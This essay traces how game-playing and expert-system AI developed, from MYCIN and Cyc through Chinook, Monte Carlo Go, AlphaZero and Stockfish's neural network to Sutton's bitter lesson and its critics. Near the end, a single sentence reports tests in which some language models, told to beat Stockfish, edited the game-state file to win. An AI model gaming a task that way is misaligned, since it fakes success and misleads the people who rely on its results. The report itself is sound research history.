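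Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who spent most of his career on this problem, liked two other examples. A program for diagnosing skin disease might conclude that a rusty car had measles. Another program approved a loan to a teenager who claimed to have held the same job for twenty years. No rule in either program was wrong, but the builders had not thought to include the facts that cars do not catch diseases and that people do not start work before they are born.

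Full-width search let a chess program play competently even in strange positions, but an expert system has no comparable method for problems outside its field.

### The market collapse was a separate event

*Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reprints a 1985 forecast that yearly sales of artificial intelligence products would rise from $719 million to $4.2 billion by 1990, with expert systems growing from $74 million to $810 million. Those sales did not materialize. By 2000, most sellers of expert-system tools had closed or moved into other software, and Teknowledge, one of the first companies in the business, had about 50 employees.

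Some customers had surely discovered that the systems were brittle, and high upkeep must have put others off. But about half of the 1985 total in that forecast was for special computers, chiefly machines built to run the programming language Lisp. Around 1987 ordinary workstations became able to run the same programs for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed, as it would have however good the rules were.

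Cheaper hardware hurt the manufacturers but helped the users. In Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, the artificial intelligence director of a large Delaware company says the company had 200 systems in use and expected 2,000 by 1990, because even sophisticated ones now ran on personal computers. Such counts call for caution, since other sources suggest far fewer systems. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, an exhibit text from 1985–86, puts the total for all of industry at several hundred. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes its system as one of very few rule-based systems ever to go into operation. The Delaware company was probably counting many small programs that the Hubble team would have left out.

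Much of the technology also survived under other names. Gaines calls this the Michie effect, after Donald Michie's observation that people stop seeing a method as artificial intelligence once they understand how it works. One leading tool for building expert systems became a product for managing "business rules", the conditions a company applies to its orders, prices and claims.

### Cyc

Lenat tried to fix brittleness by writing down the common sense that expert systems lacked. He began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas, and he and Feigenbaum made the case for it in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They argued that people in unexpected situations fall back on more general knowledge or on analogies with distant subjects, and that expert systems could do neither. A program could not learn this general knowledge by reading, because reading already depends on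 it. For example, a reader who sees that a pig is in a pen needs to know roughly how big pigs are to understand that the pen is not for writing. People would therefore have to enter the first layer of knowledge by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that in the mid-1990s the program would have enough knowledge to learn the rest from text.

An early estimate was that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. In a 2025 obituary for the project, Yuxi Liu counted 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour estimate was too low by a factor of about six. The 120-fold difference between the estimated rules and the counted assertions is less meaningful, because many of the assertions are simple facts and not general rules.

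Cyc did produce working applications. At the Cleveland Clinic, for example, it helped turn medical researchers' questions into database queries. It also let users trace an answer back through each step of reasoning. But encoding knowledge by hand was still expensive. In Project Halo, a test in the early 2000s, Lenat's company and two rival teams encoded part of a chemistry textbook at a cost of about $10,000 a page.

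Critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, replying to Lenat and Feigenbaum in 1991, objected that they had gone straight from a broad intuition about knowledge to a huge encoding project, without a theory of what the encoded statements would mean in different contexts. Pedro Domingos, who works on machine learning, later called Cyc a catastrophic failure because it never stopped needing knowledge entered by hand. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus were much more sympathetic to Cyc's aim, but complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it could do.

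Lenat defended the project until his death in 2023. That year he and Marcus argued that language models produce fluent but unreliable answers, and that a system like Cyc could check their reasoning. This is a reasonable case for explicit knowledge as a supplement, but not for the original plan, in which the program would start learning for itself once the hand-written layer was large enough. Thirty years after the expected date, that has not happened. Language models have acquired a great deal of common-sense knowledge from text without a hand-written layer, so the claim that a program needed one before it could learn by reading was wrong.

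### Checkers gave way

Games avoid most of these difficulties, and the methods of computer chess worked even better in checkers than in chess. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989. It used alpha-beta search, a hand-tuned evaluation function, an opening library, and endgame databases.

Chinook's great opponent was Marion Tinsley, a mathematician who had lost only a handful of games in forty years. Tinsley won their first match, in 1992, by four wins to two with the other games drawn. The rematch two years later opened with six draws. Tinsley then resigned because of ill health, so Chinook took the title without having beaten him in a match. He died of cancer eight months later. When Chinook was retired in 1997, its rating was about 200 points above that of the best human player.

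Chinook searched at least 19 plies in the games against Tinsley. Its endgame databases eventually covered all 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces, and the program's search could sometimes reach these positions within the first few moves of a game. The databases gave the exact result for each position instead of an estimate, so the evaluation function mattered less and less.

In 2007 Schaeffer's group proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backwards from the end of the game to build databases of 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces, and forwards from the start until every line they needed reached a known result. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the proof examined only a tiny fraction of them because showing that Black can hold a draw, for instance, requires only one good reply to each of White's moves. The proof used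 no learning, and its result does not depend on anyone's judgment about checkers.

### Go did not

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. They try to surround territory and capture enemy stones by filling every empty point next to them. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but there are far more moves to consider. The table applies the formula for alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering to all three games.

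| Game | Typical number of legal moves | Final positions in an eight-ply search |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers, when no capture is available | 8 | 8,191 |
| Chess | 38 | 4.2 million |
| Go | 250 | 7.8 billion |

At its average speed, Deep Blue would take about a minute to search eight plies of Go and slightly less to search twelve plies of chess.

Chess machines reached master level at a depth of about eight plies, so searching that deep in Go was not hopeless. The evaluation function was the worse problem. Counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning in chess, but Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on whether the opponent can capture them. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Whether a half-built group will get its two eyes may depend on a sequence of twenty or more moves, or on a single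 stone on the other side of the board. If a program misjudges a group of 20 stones, its estimate of the score is off by about 40 points, and a few points often decide a game between strong players.

Quiescence search does not help much in Go either. A chess program can play out the captures and then count the material, but a Go board may have several unsettled groups at once, and they can all stay unsettled for another fifty moves.

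Small boards help separate the two causes. A player on a 9-by-9 Go board has at most 81 moves to choose from, and usually about as many as in chess. If the number of moves had been the only problem, chess methods should have produced very strong programs on that board, but they did not.

Programmers therefore fell back on hand-written knowledge, with small local searches to settle particular fights. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, listed more than 50 major components that a strong program needs, and a weakness in any one of them could lose the game. Around 2000 the makers of the best programs claimed a rank of 3 kyu, a middling amateur level, but most experts put them nearer 8 kyu. (Kyu ranks count down towards 1 as a player improves, and the dan ranks of stronger players then count up.)

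Even 8 kyu overstated the programs' strength against someone who knew their habits. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur who also wrote Go programs, gave The Many Faces of Go a head start of 29 stones and still won. A person of 8 kyu would normally need about a dozen against him. This was another example of brittleness, since the program's rules worked in ordinary positions and Müller steered the game into unusual ones.

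### Playing at random to the end

Go programs progressed when programmers stopped writing evaluation functions. In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann tried evaluating a Go position by having the computer finish the game many times with more or less random moves and averaging the results. The score of a finished game can be counted, so the program doesn't need hand-written rules for evaluating unfinished positions.

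Random games are a poor guide if the program spends them evenly on good and bad moves. In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone combined them with a growing search tree, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for choosing which move to try next in the same year. The program picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the move, w the number of those games it won, N the number of games from the position in total, and c a constant that controls how adventurous the search is. Suppose the program has tried move A 60 times and won 36, and has tried move B 10 times and won 5. With c at 0.5, A scores 0.60 + 0.13 = 0.73 and B scores 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83. The program tries B next, although A has the better record, because ten games say little about B. If B keeps losing, its score soon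 falls below A's and the program goes back to A.

The win counts apply only to the game in progress and are not carried over to the next, so by the definition used here this is search, not learning. The method made Go programs much stronger. In 2008 MoGo, running on 800 processors, beat the professional Kim Myungwan with a head start of nine stones. By 2013 Crazy Stone could beat another professional with a head start of four. Crazy Stone was no longer purely hand-coded by then, because Coulom had fitted the values of its move patterns to records of human games. Programs beat top professionals on equal terms only after neural networks took over much of the evaluation of positions and moves, first in AlphaGo and then in its successor AlphaZero.

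### What chess has and medicine lacks

Monte Carlo search requires a program that can play a game to its end in a fraction of a second and determine for certain who won. Alpha-beta search similarly requires the exact result of each move. A program can compute that result in every board game in this history, but it can't do the same for decisions in medicine.

| | Exact rules | Full information | Cheap simulation | Clear result | Easy evaluation partway through |
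|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Configuring computers | Yes, but they keep changing | Yes, once the order is complete | Partly | Yes, when the machine is assembled | Partly |
| Treating infections | No | No | No | Often late and uncertain | No |

On the 1991 panel that Levinson and colleagues recorded, David Wilkins listed problems that a chess program can ignore but a program in the real world cannot, including noise, failed actions and new kinds of events. A bishop always reaches the square it moves to, but a drug may not reach the infection, and the patient may not take it. Wilkins also pointed out that it can be hard to tell whether the latest work is an improvement in a field such as language understanding, which has nothing like the result of a game. MYCIN's evaluators had the same trouble because specialists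 often disagreed about prescriptions.

Full information is probably the least essential of these conditions. Matthew Ginsberg's bridge program GIB handled hidden cards by generating about 50 possible arrangements of them and choosing the play that did best on average. In a 1998 contest in card play, it finished twelfth among 35 of the world's leading players.

GIB's bidding shows why exact rules matter more. GIB predicted the other players' bids using a database of about 7,400 hand-written rules. If a rule wrongly predicted that the opponents would reply foolishly to some bid, GIB's search rated that bid highly and favoured it. Better search found such mistakes more reliably. A program that searched for treatments using a hand-written model of the human body would risk favouring the treatments about which the model was most wrong. In chess, search can exploit errors only in the evaluation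 function, because the program's rules for moves are the exact rules of the game. Deeper search makes errors in the evaluation function less important.

MYCIN's builders listed conditions that a problem should meet to suit their kind of program. The possible answers should form a fixed list, the field should be narrow enough to encode in a reasonable time, and a limited vocabulary should be enough to describe every case. MYCIN met these conditions by leaving out most of medicine, which is why it could match specialists on ten cases of meningitis but could not help with diarrhoea.

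### Where rules are still at work

Rule-based programs remain common in 2026, mostly in fields where people had written the rules before any program existed. Tax is the clearest case, because a tax rule decides what the right answer is, whereas a specialist's rule about bacteria only approximates something in nature. Direct File, the free filing service that the US Internal Revenue Service ran in 2024 and 2025, contained a hand-written model of the relevant tax law that could work from an incomplete return. About 300,000 people used it in 2025, before the government closed it. Commercial tax programs also depend on encoded law. The law changes every year, so these programs need upkeep as constantly as XCON did, but the changes are published in writing on a known date, and nobody has to get them from an expert.

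Banks and insurers use business-rule software, such as the open-source engine Drools, to decide who qualifies for a product and on what terms. Manufacturers still use rules to configure complicated orders. Here too, the company sets most of the conditions itself.

Factories offer a different kind of niche. Gaines describes an expert system that monitored the fermentation tanks at a plant owned by the drug company Eli Lilly. Within weeks it was reaching the same conclusions as the engineer whose judgment it copied, and it saved him 40 hours a month. The tanks were a small, closed environment with many instruments, and the program paged a person whenever it found a problem or could not reach a firm conclusion.

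Hospitals still use rules mainly to check decisions doctors have already made. Prescribing software warns of a dangerous combination of drugs or a known allergy. This requires only two facts from the patient's record, whereas MYCIN needed answers to 50 or 60 questions. Even in this narrow job, rules still often fail to fit the individual case. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts, often because the warning was correct in general but irrelevant to the patient.

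Language models have begun to ease the bottleneck of writing rules by hand. In 2025 Amazon released a service that checks a chatbot's answers against formal rules. A language model drafts the rules from a company's policy document, and a person reviews and corrects them, much as specialists did when MYCIN printed a new rule for their approval.

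## What changed when chess programs began to learn?

In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish 8. Stockfish, a free program written by volunteers, was far stronger than Deep Blue.

Stockfish's evaluation function was still a linear formula like the one Shannon had proposed. People had chosen the features, such as mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and most had one weight for the middlegame and another for the endgame. According to Silver and colleagues, the weights were tuned both manually and automatically, so Stockfish was hand-coded to about the same degree as Deep Thought. Its developers tested each proposed change by running thousands of games against the existing version on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers.

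The search had changed more than the evaluation. With null-move pruning, the program tests what happens if a player passes and the opponent moves twice. If the player's position is still too good for the opponent to allow, the program abandons the line, because a real move would almost always be better than passing. With late-move reductions, it searches the first few moves in its ordering to full depth and the rest less deeply, unless one of them scores surprisingly well. Unlike alpha-beta's cut-offs, these rules can lead to mistakes, but they let a program look much further ahead.

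*Measuring hardware overhang*, a post from 2020, estimates how much these improvements were worth. It reports tests in which Stockfish 8 was slowed down in steps, and concludes that the program would still play at Kasparov's level, about 2850, on a 486 personal computer from 1994. By the post's benchmarks, such a machine would search perhaps 1,400 positions a second, while Deep Blue searched 90,000 times as many. Nobody ran the program on a real 486, and the ratings come from games between programs, so the comparison with Kasparov's rating is approximate. Even if the estimate is a few hundred points too high, Stockfish would still play at grandmaster level on an ordinary desktop computer of the period.

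### How AlphaZero worked

AlphaZero used a large neural network instead of a hand-written evaluation function. The network took the position as input and produced two outputs. One was a probability for every legal move, based on how promising the move looked before any search. The other was an estimate of the game's result, given as a number between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).

The program used both outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search, the method that had transformed computer Go. Instead of finishing each game with random moves, it stopped at the first new position it reached and used the network's estimate. To decide which move to explore next, it picked the one with the highest value of

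Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average estimate from the times it has tried the move, P the network's probability for the move, n the number of times it has tried it, and N the number of tries for all moves together. The constant c is about 1.25. Here is an invented case after 100 tries, leaving out a few minor moves.

| Move | Network's probability | Times tried | Average estimate | Value |
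|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.20 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The program tries B next. Under the rule that Go programs used in 2006, it would have tried C, because it had hardly searched that move. The network's low probability for C steers the search away from it, much as a master ignores most legal moves. The old plausible-move filters removed moves for good, but this search will still try C if it runs long enough.

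The network started with random weights, so its first games were nonsense. For each move in training, the program ran 800 of these tries and then chose a move, usually one it had tried often. After the game, it adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate. If the network gave a position 0.3 and the player went on to win, the error is 0.7 squared, or 0.49. The second term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the share of tries each move received in the search, π. If the network gave a move 0.4 and the search spent 600 of its 800 tries on it, training pushes the 0.4 towards 0.75. The last term discourages very large weights, θ.

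Most of the improvement comes from the second term. A search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network learns to predict what the search would choose. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds even better moves.

KnightCap had learned little from self-play in the 1990s because its games were too alike. AlphaZero added random noise to its move probabilities during training, which made it try unusual moves. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialized chips. One chip would have taken about five years to produce the same games.

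People still wrote a good deal of AlphaZero. They supplied the rules of chess, which the search used to generate moves and recognize checkmate. They laid out the input as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, one for each kind of piece, and the output as 4,672 conceivable moves. They also designed the search, scaled the noise to the usual number of legal moves, and declared very long games drawn. But they did not specify that a queen is worth more than a pawn, and AlphaZero used no opening book or endgame databases.

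### The matches with Stockfish

AlphaZero won 28 games of the first match, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo rating points.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the match. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't use its developers' work on deciding when to think longer. Its transposition table had one gigabyte of memory, enough for about 100 million positions, but Stockfish searched about four billion a minute. The version of Stockfish was a year old and had no opening book, the two programs ran on very different hardware, and DeepMind published only ten of the games. The Chessprogramming wiki mentions the criticized conditions and a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero, but still calls the result a tremendous achievement.

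A year later DeepMind published a much fuller test in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. AlphaZero played Stockfish in 1,000 games, with three hours for each side plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish managed its own time and ran on 44 processor cores, as in the main computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, gives the score as 574.5 to 425.5.

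That is a lead of 52 points, about half the lead in the first match. Fairer conditions probably explain some of the difference, but the longer thinking time also produced more draws, which pull any score towards 50 per cent. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games with White.

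The hardware objection is harder to settle. AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million, but each AlphaZero evaluation took far more arithmetic, and its four specialized chips have no exact equivalent in ordinary processors. The best answer is that AlphaZero still won even when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

In 2017, Silver and colleagues gave an explanation that seemed plausible for why a neural network succeeded in AlphaZero after so many had failed in chess. They argued that a network sometimes misjudges a position badly. Alpha-beta search looks for extreme scores, so it tends to carry the worst error back to the move it is considering, whereas AlphaZero's search averages many estimates, which lets the errors cancel. In 2020, however, an alpha-beta program with a neural network became the strongest chess player in the world.

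### Leela and the last hand-coded champion

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so volunteers rebuilt it from the published description. Their program, Leela Chess Zero, learned from games it played on its supporters' computers. In 2019 it took the title from Stockfish at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the most important computer chess event.

Hand-coded chess programs also kept improving. In its January 2020 release notes, the Stockfish project estimated that version 11 was 150 rating points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. The estimate came from games within one family of programs, a method that overstated a later gain by about two-thirds. Even if the true gain was only 90 points, Stockfish 11 was probably stronger than the AlphaZero that played the 1,000-game match, though the two never met. The developers also estimated that Stockfish 11, running on a four-core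 desktop, could match the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time.

Stockfish regained the TCEC title in October 2019, still with its hand-written evaluation, and lost it to Leela again in 2020. That spring, Leela also won the final of another long event by 106 to 94, according to *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. That is a score of 53 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of only about 20 Elo points. For more than two years after AlphaZero, the best hand-written evaluation and the best learned one were close to equal, at least on the hardware each was built for.

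### A network inside an alpha-beta program

The tie ended when Stockfish adopted a neural network of its own, based on a small, fast design that Yu Nasu had created in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess. The design is called NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network".

The first version of the network in Stockfish had about 41,000 inputs for each side, one for every combination of a king's square with the kind and square of another piece. Only about 30 were switched on in any position. The first layer added up a list of 256 numbers for each of these, which took about 7,700 additions. But a normal move changes only one piece's square, so the program could update the total by subtracting one list and adding another, which took about 500 operations. Programs had long updated the keys for their transposition tables in the same way. Because these updates were quick and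 the remaining layers were tiny, Stockfish could run the network on an ordinary processor. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* says the program ran at about half its former speed.

The network that replaced the hand-written formula learned from millions of positions, which Stockfish had scored by using that formula in a search to a moderate depth. The network could surpass the formula because it learned to predict the score the formula would give several moves later, an idea Samuel had used in checkers in the 1950s.

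Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, from August 2020, gives the cleanest measurement of what learning added, because it compares two versions of the program that differed only in their evaluation. The version with the neural network was 93 Elo points stronger over 60,000 fast games and 89 points stronger over 40,000 longer ones. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported that Stockfish 12, released the following month, was about 130 points stronger than version 11, though other tuning contributed to that gain.

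The Stockfish project kept the old formula for a few more years as a quick way to score lopsided positions. In version 16.1, released in 2024, it replaced the formula with a second, smaller network. Deep Blue's chip had similarly divided its work between a fast evaluation and a slow one.

People have since gone back to choosing features, this time as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and gained up to 46 points over its predecessor. Stockfish 19, released later that year, added inputs for pairs of pawns, dropped the second network and gained up to 44 more. Its network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by one of Leela's networks. The strongest chess program of 2026 combines alpha-beta search from the 1950s, a network design from shogi, and training data from Leela, a descendant of AlphaZero.

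In April 2026 Stockfish won its twelfth TCEC title in a row. It beat Reckless, another alpha-beta program with a neural network, 59 to 41 in the final, according to *TCEC S29 Superfinal*. Leela had lost the six previous finals, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100. It sometimes finishes ahead of Stockfish in shorter events, as Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* reports. These results can't show which kind of search is better, because Stockfish may use up to 512 processor threads while Leela runs on eight graphics cards.

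### Hardware, search and learning

Chess programs gained well over 1,000 rating points between the mid-1990s and 2020, while computers became hundreds of times faster. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the programs' strength.

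That figure overstates hardware's contribution. Software improved over the same decades, so it is hard to separate the two effects with a statistical comparison across years. Researchers can separate them by running old and new programs on the same machine.

| Comparison | Result | Learned evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) against Stockfish (2020), with 1,000 times as much time for Fruit | Stockfish won easily | No |
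| Rebel 6 (mid-1990s) against Stockfish 13 (2021), equal time | Stockfish ahead by about 941 points | Yes, in Stockfish |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) against Stockfish 13 | Version 3 needed about 32 times the computation to draw level | Yes, in version 13 |
| Stockfish with and without its network (2020) | Network ahead by about 90 points | The only difference |

The Fruit result, which a contributor to *The future of computer chess* describes, reveals the most about hand-coded chess. Fruit was a strong program, but fifteen years of improvements in search and hand-written evaluation outweighed its thousandfold advantage in time.

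*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports the Rebel and Stockfish 3 tests. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none. Running on a modern machine, about 200 times as fast as a 1994 one, had raised Rebel's rating by only 274 points, so the paper attributes 23 per cent of the total progress to hardware and 77 per cent to software.

Those percentages depend on which program gets the faster machine. Rebel gained about 36 points per doubling of speed. Stockfish 13 needed only 20,000 positions per move to equal Rebel on modern hardware, and at 17.5 million per move it was 941 points better, a gain of about 96 points per doubling. Much of the benefit of new software came from its better use of new hardware, so no single split between the two is correct.

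The direct contribution of learning is easier to put limits on. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a rule from Stockfish's tests that equates 93 points with slightly less than a doubling of speed. At Regan's estimate of 30 points per doubling for 2014, 93 points equal about an eightfold increase in speed. Either way, the switch to a network was a large step for a single change but a small part of the rise in playing strength since Deep Blue. Most of that rise came before top programs used learned evaluations. Since 2020, however, much of the progress has come from better networks and training data.

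### Old concepts and new ones

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that the program found much of human chess theory for itself, including common openings and ideas about king safety and pawn structure. It also gave up material more readily than earlier programs, for advantages that helped it only much later.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for these ideas inside the network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). Many of the concepts they tested were features from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function. For each concept, they fitted a simple formula to predict it from the network's internal numbers, then tested the formula on new positions. The predictions were often accurate, and were better when based on numbers from the middle of the network than on the raw board. Early in training, the network learned piece values close to the textbook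 ones, and its knowledge of openings then grew rapidly. The method shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses a concept as a player would.

Lisa Schut and colleagues then searched for ideas that people did not already have. They compared lines that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for directions in the network's internal numbers that separated the two. They kept those that were rare in human games and helped train a weaker copy of the network. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar ones, and then did better on a new set. The study had only four participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement would last or carry over to real games. Still, the specialists were learning from the machine, which reverses the direction of knowledge engineering.

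### Playing without search

AlphaZero's network can choose a move without search by playing the one to which it assigns the highest probability. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind used Stockfish to score every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the scores. Without search, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, where ratings run higher than FIDE's, but only 2299 against other programs there.

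Such a network still depends on search, but Stockfish did that search before the training, to produce the 15 billion scores the network learned from. Networks may also learn to look ahead internally. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that they could predict the best move two turns later from the internal numbers of Leela's network, with 92 per cent accuracy in positions that had one clearly best line.

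Adding a little search helps a lot. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (*Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, 2025) trained a network to place positions in a space that runs from lost to won. Their program considered only the three most promising moves at each step. Its rating rose from 2115 when it searched two plies ahead to 2593 when it searched six, an average of nearly 120 points per ply. They measured the rating against versions of Stockfish with artificially limited strength, so it isn't equivalent to a human rating.

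### Language models at the board

Language models learned some chess as a by-product of training on text, which includes many written records of games. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played at a rating of about 1750, above the average tournament player, although it attempted an illegal move in 16 per cent of its games. Newer models built for conversation often played worse. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a tournament for eight general-purpose models, which OpenAI's o3 won by beating xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the games, estimated o3's rating at about 1200 and Grok's at about 800.

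Engine lists rate even a phone program thousands of points higher than that, and a model with access to a computer may use other means to win. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, some models told to beat Stockfish edited the file that held the position instead of outplaying the engine.

By 2026 AI coding agents were also writing complete chess engines. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tested a collection of these engines against a fixed panel of opponents, including programs rated 1820 and 2150. The engines use standard components that people developed over several decades, such as a move generator, an evaluation function and a search, but a program that learned from data writes the code.

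## What lesson do researchers draw about hand-coded knowledge and learning?

The best-known lesson from computer chess comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, and by a wide margin. His first example was chess, followed by Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

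Sutton's argument starts from the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A researcher with a project of a few years tends to treat the available machine as fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add what people know. This works at first, but the gains level off, and the added knowledge complicates the program and makes it less able to benefit from a faster machine. Someone with a simpler method then overtakes it. Sutton thought that only search and learning could use extra computation without apparent limit, so he wanted researchers to build in methods of discovery rather than what they had already discovered.

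By Belle's figures, each doubling of a chess program's speed was worth about 77 rating points, so two doublings would add slightly more than chess knowledge worth 150 points. If speed doubles every two years, a programmer who spends four years writing that knowledge gains about as much as one who waits and buys a new computer, but the first programmer can buy the new computer too. The knowledge is wasted only if it slows the program down, takes time from work on the search, or duplicates what a deeper search finds anyway. Sutton agreed that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but claimed that they do in practice, partly because researchers become attached to one approach.

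### Does Deep Blue fit the lesson?

Deep Blue provides evidence about search but little evidence about learning. Sutton acknowledged that learning did not play a big role in it, but others have obscured this. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) summarizes the example as a victory for chess computers "simply fed lots of game data", which misdescribes both how Deep Blue won and what Sutton wrote.

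The history mostly supports Sutton on search. Programs that imitated masters, such as CAPS-II and PARADISE, never became strong players of the whole game. Hitech's extra knowledge also seemed to be worth about 185 points less at nine plies than at four, as we would expect if Sutton is right.

Sutton's account of the losing side is less accurate. Nearly all the leading chess programmers had switched to full-width search by about 1980, but he wrote that most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game and watched the 1997 result with dismay. The reluctance that Marsland described in 1991 was among artificial intelligence researchers in general.

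Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about computing, calls it a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge. His example is a rook behind a pawn that might open the file by capturing an enemy pawn. Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open file before the capture happened. Its builders considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match, which unsettled Kasparov. After losing in 1996, they had put such features ahead of speed because they did not think speed was enough.

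Nielsen mainly objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods ultimately win, because a researcher can't tell from it whether to expect this in five years or a hundred. The best chess programs used hand-written evaluation functions from the 1950s until about 2020, when replacing Stockfish's with a learned one added about 90 rating points. The gain from learning was clear, but it came too late to help anyone building a chess machine in 1990.

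Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, but admits to having no evidence. A rough calculation supports the guess. AlphaZero's practice games took the equivalent of five years on one of Google's chips, which could perform about 90 trillion simple operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could perform about one trillion, so it would have needed more than 400 years to play the same games.

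Sutton has since put the lesson in a form that fits chess better. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that AI does need sophisticated algorithms, as long as they scale with computation. Chess programmers invented many such algorithms, and their ideas about search are a large part of why Stockfish 13 gained far more from each doubling of speed than Rebel, a mid-1990s program.

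### The human work that remains

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent much of his career at MIT, replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learned systems still depend on human ingenuity, only in less visible places.

Brooks's first example was the convolutional network, then the standard program for labelling pictures. Its designers make it apply the same small detectors at every position in the image, so it does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Brooks estimated that training would otherwise take many orders of magnitude more computation. He also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, so they do not make this mistake. A network could learn this from more labelled pictures, but people would then be supplying the knowledge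 through the labels. Brooks wanted any comparison of methods to include all the human design work, money and energy that each requires.

AlphaZero also depended on human work, since people designed its inputs, search and training. But far more of that work could be reused for other games than with Deep Blue. Much the same program learned chess, shogi and Go, whereas adapting Deep Blue to Go would have meant discarding all 8,000 of its chess features.

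Brooks also called the rising cost of training unsustainable, but companies have so far paid it. Private investment in AI in the United States could exceed $100 billion a year, according to a February 2026 essay at Econlib. The essay's conclusion is otherwise similar to Brooks's: people now apply their insight to shaping and steering systems that learn, instead of encoding intelligence directly.

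In some fields, building in knowledge still helps. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who credits progress in areas such as protein folding to combining machine learning with known facts, such as symmetries. The laws of physics do not change when a molecule is turned around, so a network with this symmetry built in does not need examples of the molecule at every angle. Rezende thinks the bitter lesson applies mainly where such knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. In chess, a player's feeling for king safety fits that description much better than the rules for moving a bishop do.

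### Marcus and the case for hybrids

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Sutton had generalized from the wrong problems. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) pointed out that games, speech recognition and picture labelling are closed-ended tasks, while understanding a news story is open-ended. Engineers also faced an open-ended problem on Apollo 13, when they had to improvise an air filter before the astronauts ran out of air.

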